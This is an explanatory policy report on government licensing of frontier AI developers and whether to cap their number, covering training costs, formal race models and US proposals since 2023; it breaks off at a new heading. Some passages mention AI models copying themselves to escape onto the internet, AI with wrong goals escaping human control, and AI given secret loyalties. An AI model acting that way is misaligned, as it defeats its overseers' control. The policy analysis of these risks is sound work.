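# Licensing Frontier AI and Limiting the Number of Developers

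## What a licence is, what a cap is, and who builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed requiring a government licence to train or release such models. A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it.

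Most licences don't limit the number of holders. Anyone who passes the driving test, for example, may drive. Frontier AI licences would probably have few holders, because few organisations can build these models and strict conditions would reduce the number further. This raises two questions. How much more closely can a government supervise a field with only a handful of developers? And how far does keeping the field small protect incumbents, the firms already in the market, from entrants, the firms trying to get in?

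### Training, weights and release

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus some fairly short code for running them. The weights start out random, so the model can do nothing useful at first. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. This takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, but the finished weights fit on a few ordinary drives, and anyone who copies them has the model.

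A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, in which case it can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. Or it can publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify. Once the weights are published, neither the developer nor a government that withdraws its licence can recall them.

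Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For frontier language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Lawmakers like the measure because it roughly tracks capability and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but doesn't need permission, so the threshold is not a licence, though a licensing law could use one to decide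 who has to apply.

### What a government can license

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier AI development into three stages that a government could license: setting up the hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In Smith's example, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would hold a licence approving the data centre for training. OpenAI would apply for a licence to train a frontier model there and, after training, for another to offer it to customers. A government could also issue a single licence for all three stages, which the developer would obtain before starting and keep only by following its terms throughout. Or it could license deployment alone and refuse a licence for any model that the developer had trained carelessly.

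A licence required only for deployment can come too late to protect a model's weights. If a data centre has poor security, a foreign government can steal the weights during training, before the developer has applied for a licence. The prospect of a refusal may encourage developers to improve security, but refusing a licence after a theft does not recover the weights.

Data-centre licences would also apply to different companies from training licences. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google trains its own frontier models, and so does SpaceX, which now owns xAI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

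A government could instead license the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers as whole businesses, as American rules for finance and insurance often do. They suggest using annual spending on AI research or on compute to decide which companies are covered. They consider individual models a poor target for rules because developers now combine several models with other software, and because a model can do much better when it gets more computing power while answering, a gain that training compute doesn't measure. Rules for the company can also cover matters that belong to no particular model, such as how staff handle secret algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether the rules should include a licence. If they did, a refusal would be more serious than the refusal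 of a model licence, because it would shut the company out of the business rather than block one product.

People often confuse licensing with milder duties. Registration requires a developer to tell the authority who it is and what it is training. Disclosure requires it to publish or hand over information, such as safety test results. An audit requires an outsider to check its conduct against a standard. A developer under any of these duties may go ahead without waiting for official approval, but one that needs a licence may not. This difference determines whether a proposal is licensing, whatever its title. A duty to pass an audit before release is therefore a form of licensing, while a "licence" that officials must give to everyone who fills in the form is a registration. Approval regulation is the usual name for a system in which nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has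 judged evidence about it, as with new drugs.

Liability, by contrast, lets the developer act freely and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. Smith traces the support for licences to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to leave to payment afterwards. A government with enough leverage may not need a licensing law at all. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues this about the United States in 2026.

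### Three ways to end up with four developers

Suppose ten companies want to train frontier models, and a few years later only four are doing it. This could happen in at least three ways.

A numerical cap is a rule that fixes the maximum number of licences, however many applicants qualify. For example, a country might allow no more than four frontier licences at a time. If ten companies apply and all meet every safety condition, officials could auction the licences, leaving six companies without one. A losing company cannot improve its position by being safer, but it can wait for a licence to become available or, if the law permits, buy a company that has one.

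Another country's licensing law sets no limit on the number of developers, but it requires every licensee to protect its weights against theft by a foreign intelligence service and to pay for a permanent team of government inspectors. Four of the ten companies can meet these conditions. The other six could pay for the training alone, but not for the conditions as well. This is a de facto cap, an unwritten limit on the number of developers that results from cost, conditions or official discretion. The relevant cost is that of getting and keeping a licence. If good security became cheaper, a fifth company could enter next year without any change in the law. Officials could produce the same outcome by leaving six applications unanswered, but in that case cheaper security would not help any of the six get a licence.

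The last country has no licensing law. Each company needs several billion dollars for chips, electricity and staff, and investors back only four of them. The market is small because entry is expensive. The law does not stop the other six, and any company that raises the money may start immediately.

All three countries have the same number of developers, but they differ in what would happen if a fifth company with plenty of money and an excellent safety record tried to enter. Where only cost keeps the field small, the company could enter. Under a de facto cap, it could enter if it met the conditions and officials let it. Under a numerical cap, it could not enter.

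Real rules will mix features of a licence and a cap. A cap of eight developers has no effect if only four companies can afford to compete, until costs fall and a ninth tries to enter. A licence condition that costs $100 million a year could put a start-up out of business but would barely affect a company that spends $10 billion on compute every quarter. The effect of any licensing rule therefore depends a good deal on who is already in the market and what it costs to enter.

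### Who the frontier developers are in late 2026

In August 2026, the Center for American Progress identified OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) as the three clear leaders in frontier AI, all with core operations in the US. It named Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other American companies developing frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the organisation's capabilities index in November. The index combines many capability tests into one score.

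Other lists differ. Ball and Ramakrishnan spoke in 2025 of five to ten American firms. Epoch AI tracks five developers with very large computing resources, and its five include SpaceXAI, the former xAI, which is missing from the think tank's list. Epoch AI estimates their computing capacity at the end of 2025 as follows, taking one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the unit:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
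|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain, and a year of very fast building has passed since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs things like advertising and video recommendations, or is in clouds that rent to anyone who can pay. So there was enough hardware for more frontier developers than existed, if they could pay for it.

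It is harder to say whether the Chinese companies count as frontier developers. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* reproduces a June 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score, 61.4. Alibaba's best model scored 56.6, MiniMax's 54.7, Xiaomi's 53.8 and DeepSeek's 51.5. Grok 4.3, from xAI, one of the five American giants, scored 53.2, behind three of the Chinese firms' models. The American leaders have released stronger models since then.

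Chinese developers have much less to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site. They matter for licensing because some of them, including DeepSeek, publish their weights. Epoch AI judged in May that such models were not far behind in quality, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes open-weight models as more competitive than ever. An American licence for training would not bind a company that trains in China, and people could still download its published weights unless the law dealt with them separately.

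### What a frontier training run costs

Few people outside the companies know what the largest training runs of late 2026 cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to chart the cost of the most expensive run on record over time. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times the figure for OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. These estimates cover hardware and energy but not staff. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

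The true maximum is probably higher. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would multiply them by about 43 over three years, whereas Poleg's chart shows a tenfold increase. Growth may have slowed, but missing data seems the more likely explanation, because Epoch AI has few compute figures for closed models after early 2025 and frontier developers now disclose less than they used to.

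One can also start from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars like this:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

The largest training run whose size is known is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. An H100 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the run achieved a quarter of that speed, it needed about 560 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.1 billion at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed and $1.50 to $3 an hour for ordinary training, which put the cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. They chose those values for Chinese firms with somewhat weaker chips, so the top of the range is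 probably too high for an American run. Later models have very likely used more compute than Grok 4, on chips that do more per dollar. A fair working figure is $1 billion, accurate to within a factor of three.

However, the run that produces the finished model accounts for less than half of research compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models it did not release. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at another Chinese developer, Z.ai. A company that wants to lead therefore has to budget several times the cost of the final run.

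A company content to follow may need much less, because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders, or train on the output of their models. MiniMax's higher share fits that account and Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. The absolute sums are more telling. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, less than a third of what OpenAI had spent on final runs alone in 2024, and by the following June it had a model within seven points of the top of the ranking. (That model came later and may have cost more.)

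Staying at the frontier, however, costs billions of dollars a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute during 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, citing the documents for the company's stock-market listing.

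Developers inside a large, profitable company can draw on its other businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together were still investing less than their operating cash flow, though they were on course to exceed it within the year. Anthropic has relied on lenders. When it announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the building programme. Lenders are evidently willing to lend heavily to a developer that has already reached the frontier, but a newcomer would have to borrow without a model to show them.

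## Arguments for and against limiting the number of developers

The cost of staying at the frontier already keeps the number of developers small. People who want the law to limit it too rely mainly on two arguments. One is that developers in a race skimp on safety, and skimp more when they have more rivals. The other is that every extra developer adds another chance of a terrible mistake, even if nobody is racing. Both arguments have simple mathematical versions, which make their assumptions fairly easy to see.

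### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

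The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but a small one if they range from 0 to 20.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

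Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

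s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. With more teams, each team wins less often, so its own recklessness harms it less often, but cutting corners still gives it the same advantage.

But an added team doesn't always raise the danger. When the formula gives a value of s above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 1, up to five teams can race with no risk, and a sixth raises the risk to 17 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, ten teams can race safely.

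The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, because strong ones have little reason to take the risk. Adding rivals makes a team of any given strength take more risks, but it also makes a weak team less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the danger is 72 per cent with five teams and 56 per cent with two. With μ = 5, it is 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two. Five teams become safer than two when μ exceeds about 3.8. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead, which increases the danger.

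Nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies, so the model gives a reason to worry about a fifth developer but no estimate of how much. It also assumes that only the winner is dangerous, which fits frontier AI poorly because several developers have models of similar capability and any of them could do damage. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxed this assumption in a model with two developers and found that the danger rises as the loser's precautions matter more. In this model, laggards take more risks, and each developer is tempted to rely on the other's caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified AI race were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

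If a licence condition could make every developer choose full safety (s = 1), the number of developers would no longer matter in Armstrong's model. The case for a cap therefore holds only if governments cannot enforce safety directly, or can do so only when there are few developers to watch.

### One mistaken developer is enough

An extra developer can add danger even when every developer means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which each member of a group can act without the others' agreement. Even if most members realise that an action is harmful and hold back, the harm still happens if one member misjudges it. One of the paper's examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret, but the staff of a magazine,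 the *Progressive*, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be a similar step.

If each of N developers independently misjudges a dangerous step with probability p, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is 5 per cent, the risk is 14 per cent with three developers, 40 per cent with ten and 79 per cent with thirty. A cap that cut the number of developers from ten to three would reduce the risk by almost two-thirds.

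But frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and run similar tests, so they will often misjudge the same things. To see how much this matters, suppose that for a fraction c of decisions all the developers share one judgement, right or wrong, and that they judge the remainder separately. Then c is the correlation between any two developers' errors, and the chance that someone goes ahead becomes c × p + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]. With p still at 5 per cent:

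| Correlation between errors | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 23% | 42% |
| 0.77 | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models and reports that they often give the same wrong answer, and that the more accurate ones agree more. Both studies measure the errors of models, most of them now old, and the people who decide whether to release a model may well differ more than their models do. The 0.77 figure is therefore only an illustration, but at that correlation, going from ten developers to three lowers the danger by 6 percentage points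 instead of 26.

The risk also depends on how often each developer takes a dangerous step. If errors are independent, three developers that each face ten such decisions have the same 79 per cent chance of at least one mistake between them as thirty developers that face one each. A cap would lose some of its benefit if the remaining developers took over the others' chips and customers and trained more models as a result.

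None of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest involves reducing the number of people who could act. Members of the group can share their evidence, hold a vote, or defer to an institution with authority over the decision. Or each can require a bigger expected benefit before acting alone, which works even if they can't communicate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this last point, arguing that people who know they are fallible, and allow for it, largely avoid the problem. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that defiant individuals have often turned out to be right, which *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes as grounds for rejecting their advice.

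A licence requires developers to defer to an institution. If they need permission to publish the weights of models above some level of capability, the main danger is that the regulator misjudges the policy, and that danger doesn't grow in proportion to the number of applicants. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for licensing than for a cap on the number of developers.

### What a smaller field loses

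The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. Suppose each developer has an independent one-in-five chance of finding a reliable way to control very capable models. The chance that at least one succeeds is 20 per cent with one developer, 49 per cent with three and 89 per cent with ten. A smaller field will probably try fewer approaches to safety.

Having more developers may mean that more methods are tried, but a good method helps only if the other developers adopt it, whereas an accident at one company can harm everyone. If a careful developer builds a safe system three months before a careless one builds an unsafe system, the head start may not help much. Ten developers that all try the same method also provide little more variety than one, so the more alike developers are, the less their number matters to the case for or against a limit.

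Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied how the market learns about AI safety from what each company releases. Their model has two firms, and each decides whether to deploy its AI now or test it privately first. Deployment reveals whether the technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Competition can make the firms deploy too early, because the first to market wins more customers. But it can also make them wait too long, because each would like to learn from the other's deployment. When early deployment is worth the risk, society does best if both firms deploy, because their technologies may differ and society can learn from each.

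This is an argument against shutting out the second firm, but only for harms that a firm can undo, which don't include the theft or publication of weights. Choi and colleagues also find that a reckless rush is more likely when the two technologies are similar. A firm with a safe product can then expect its rival's product to be safe too, so it has more to gain from being first.

Dependence on a few AI systems also risks a single point of failure. If banks and hospitals all use the same few systems, a flaw in one can disrupt a large part of the economy at once, as Choi and colleagues point out. A cap on licences to deploy would make this more likely by limiting the alternatives. A market with few developers because entry is expensive has the same weakness, but a customer or government that wants another supplier can at least pay for one.

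### Merging everything into one project

The strictest limit would allow only one developer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if the West merged its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Their best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is.

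A single project would have no Western rival to race against. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit would be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and because governments could regulate a race between several companies. Rivalry also does some good, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

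Limiting the number of developers could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling all Western computing power in one project might increase the American lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when the technology becomes dangerous without falling behind. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

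The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the best protection the government has. It would also be a more attractive target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. On balance, Forethought expects a single project's model weights to be harder to steal. That would keep out weaker attackers more reliably than China, which would have the means and a stronger reason to try.

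It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would control more resources than any one company does now, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to them. It would also probably work more closely with the US government, because the president and the few senior officials who deal with AI would not have to divide their time among several projects. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could use such a project to seize power, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties that no outsider could detect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that, after a fast enough surge in AI capability, the first project to succeed becomes a world government in practice.

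The law could limit what a single project may do, for instance by letting it train and test models but leaving private companies to adapt them and sell access. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such limits would hold once the project became very powerful. A government can repeal legal limits, whereas rivals restrain a company even against its will.

Their conclusion depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it reduced the risk appreciably. They also list several other ways they could be wrong. For example, regulation may fail to control a race between companies.

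A cap of four licences would be much less drastic than a merger. Four companies could still compete for customers and expose one another's failures, and a conspiracy at one would have to get past the other three. But each would have more power than it would among ten, and the officials who choose the four would gain power too. Licensing is also possible without a cap. Davidson and Hadshar mention that several projects could be regulated by requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable AI.

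### Newer models of the race

Some economic research from 2026 supports limiting the number of developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the danger rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a firm that quit would still suffer from a catastrophe but would lose its chance of winning.

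The effect of extra resources per firm also changes at that number. In a small enough field, richer firms are safer because they can move fast and still take precautions. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain may therefore help. This is about the strongest support for a cap in the formal work, and it would mean giving money or computing power to companies already protected from competition. The summary also mentions the option of a cautious public project, which would add a developer but could still make the private ones slow down.

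Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the comparison. In his model each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down leaves more time for safety research, but the lab may lose a commercial prize to a rival. The lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

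where r is the lab's monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves its odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The lab compares the whole benefit of its own speed with only one Nth of the danger, which is why N multiplies r. The other term grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. For two, three and four labs the threshold is 5.0, 8.3 and 10.6 per cent a month.

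| Arrangement in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 75% |
| Three labs, one of which slows to the pace best for all three | 57% |
| Two labs racing | 53% |
| Three labs under a common speed rule that delays them by at most a year | 47% |
| Three labs under a common speed rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the figures themselves, which are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it. Going from five labs to four changes nothing, because in both cases the labs are already racing as fast as the model allows. Going from three to two helps a lot, but a common speed rule for all three helps slightly more, even if it slows them by only a year. Licence conditions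 could impose such a rule, whereas a cap alone would leave the licensees free to race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, whereas Gan gives each lab its own computing power, which disappears if the lab does. A fixed total seems closer to what would happen under a real cap, since cloud companies would rent a closed developer's chips to someone else, quite possibly a licensee. Gan also tried a version in which each lab carries its own fixed amount of danger, so a new lab adds to the total. In that version, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but overall risk still rose in every case he calculated.

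Gan's most awkward result for supporters of licensing is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This is an ideal case because, as Gan says, real publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals. Still, a licensing regime that made developers more secretive would remove one of the things that could slow them down.

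Self-interested firms may also slow down without a cap on the number of developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In the model, AI becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other notices.

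Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues partly explain the difference. Knowing rivals' capabilities does harm when a tiny lead guarantees victory, because close rivals then compete intensely for it. This knowledge often helps when luck plays a bigger part, because firms that learn they are far apart compete less hard. A small lead probably isn't decisive in the commercial market, because customers can switch from one AI model to another, but it might be in a race to build AI that improves itself.

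Neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Choi and colleagues model more than two firms. Their models show how two firms might behave, but a legislator can't use them to determine whether four would be safer than eight.

### Developers outside the regime

In all these models, N is the number of developers who can build the technology, including those that a national licensing law doesn't reach. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 of them by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. The paper defines the frontier broadly, but a national cap leaves out a large part of the field under any definition that includes China. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead counts the developers that offer the best available quality for the price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and the eight include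 American and Chinese companies.

Suppose five of the world's ten developers are American and the United States allows only three of them to continue, leaving eight worldwide. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs falls from 40 per cent to 34, compared with 14 if the whole world had only three. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that when each nation makes its own rules, a step is most likely to go ahead in the nation that judges it most favourably. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models only two racers, roughly the United States and China, so closing some American companies would not change the number of racers in its model.

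A domestic cap could intensify the race with China if it slowed American progress. The American lead would shrink, and by Davidson and Hadshar's reasoning the United States would then have more reason to hurry. But the cap might instead widen the lead by concentrating chips and talent in a few stronger companies. None of the models shows which outcome is more likely.

Domestic enforcement is also uncertain. Gan notes that even when every lab obeys a common speed rule, a lab could improve its chances of winning by secretly breaking it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that a few developers are easier to watch than many, which would make such cheating harder to hide. But regulators also have to watch companies without a licence, because a developer that trains in secret still adds to the number of developers, and no inspector is checking its precautions.

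## Proposals to license frontier AI since 2023

The theoretical case for having fewer developers has had little influence on actual proposals. The clearest exception is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in October 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. No major American proposal since 2023 sets a maximum number of licences, so any developer that met the conditions could get one. The American proposals differ in how demanding the conditions are and in whether an official can refuse a licence.

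### The first calls for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Altman wanted those standards to include tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors to check compliance. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. He gave no figure for either. He said the licensing requirement should apply to future systems and not to existing models.

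Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Altman expected many people to build models but only a small number to build the most capable ones. He saw dangers in that, but also benefits, including that the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. He thought there had to be enough of them to give consumers a choice and to try different ideas, and that the market was valuable enough to attract them. He did not ask for a cap, but a licence with demanding conditions could also keep the number of developers small, and critics soon accused him of wanting that.

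In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) set out the reasoning in more detail. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly. If a model can be dangerous before anyone notices and can't be recalled once it has spread, a regulator that waits for harm will often act too late.

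Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, including risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring afterwards. A government could enforce these standards by giving an authority the power to punish violations, or by licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". Licensing development, which they raised only as a possibility, would let officials stop a model before anyone could test it. They did not name a licensing agency or specify penalties. They suggested initially identifying the relevant models by their very large amount of training compute, but conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law.

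Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who had led the May hearing, published a one-page framework for legislation in September 2023. It proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The body could audit applicants. The framework set no compute threshold and no fine for working without a licence, and it remained an outline.

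### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that Congress turn the US AI Safety Institute, then a small testing body inside the Commerce Department, into an independent regulator. A panel of commissioners from both parties would run it, and industry fees could fund it. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a licence to train any model above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including a way to shut down a system that proved too dangerous. The method that put Grok 4's training cost at $1.1 billion gives about $22 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which far more companies could afford than the handful at the frontier.

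Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. Roughly a hundred H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what any frontier developer has, would put a data centre over this threshold. Even at full speed, those chips would take over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Such a low threshold might stop a developer from splitting a secret training run among many small sites, but it would also put many ordinary businesses under a regulator created for extreme risks.

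The application licence would cover products built on a licensed model, as well as modifications that made such a model more capable. Applicants would declare the product's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic for a product similar enough to one already licensed.

ControlAI would pair the licences with bans that apply even below the compute thresholds. Nobody could build an AI that surpasses people at general tasks, and no AI could improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban, read literally, would outlaw what every leading developer now does. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. The plan sets no fines and no maximum number of licences, but the number would matter little under these bans, because no licensee could build the systems that frontier developers are trying to build.

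### From licences to compulsory testing

By May 2025, OpenAI was no longer asking Congress for an agency that could refuse AI developers a license. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how a European-style system of prior approval would affect the American lead in AI, and Altman answered that it would be disastrous. Cruz had described the system as heavy-handed, so Altman's answer did not necessarily rule out every form of licensing.

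Hawley and Blumenthal also changed their approach. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department materials such as code and model weights on request. Those that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

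The bill makes deployment conditional on taking part in the tests, but it doesn't set a standard that models must meet. A developer that cooperated could apparently still release a model that did badly. The bill would therefore create a compulsory inspection rather than a full licence. The department would, however, have to propose options for permanent oversight to Congress, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one of them. The bill doesn't limit the number of developers, and Congress has not passed it.

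The same year, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate whole companies. It includes no licence and no limit on the number of developers, but its spending test matters for the later bills because it can exempt a small company that trains one large model. In 2026 both Anthropic and Congress combined a spending test with a compute test.

### Two companies' plans in June 2026

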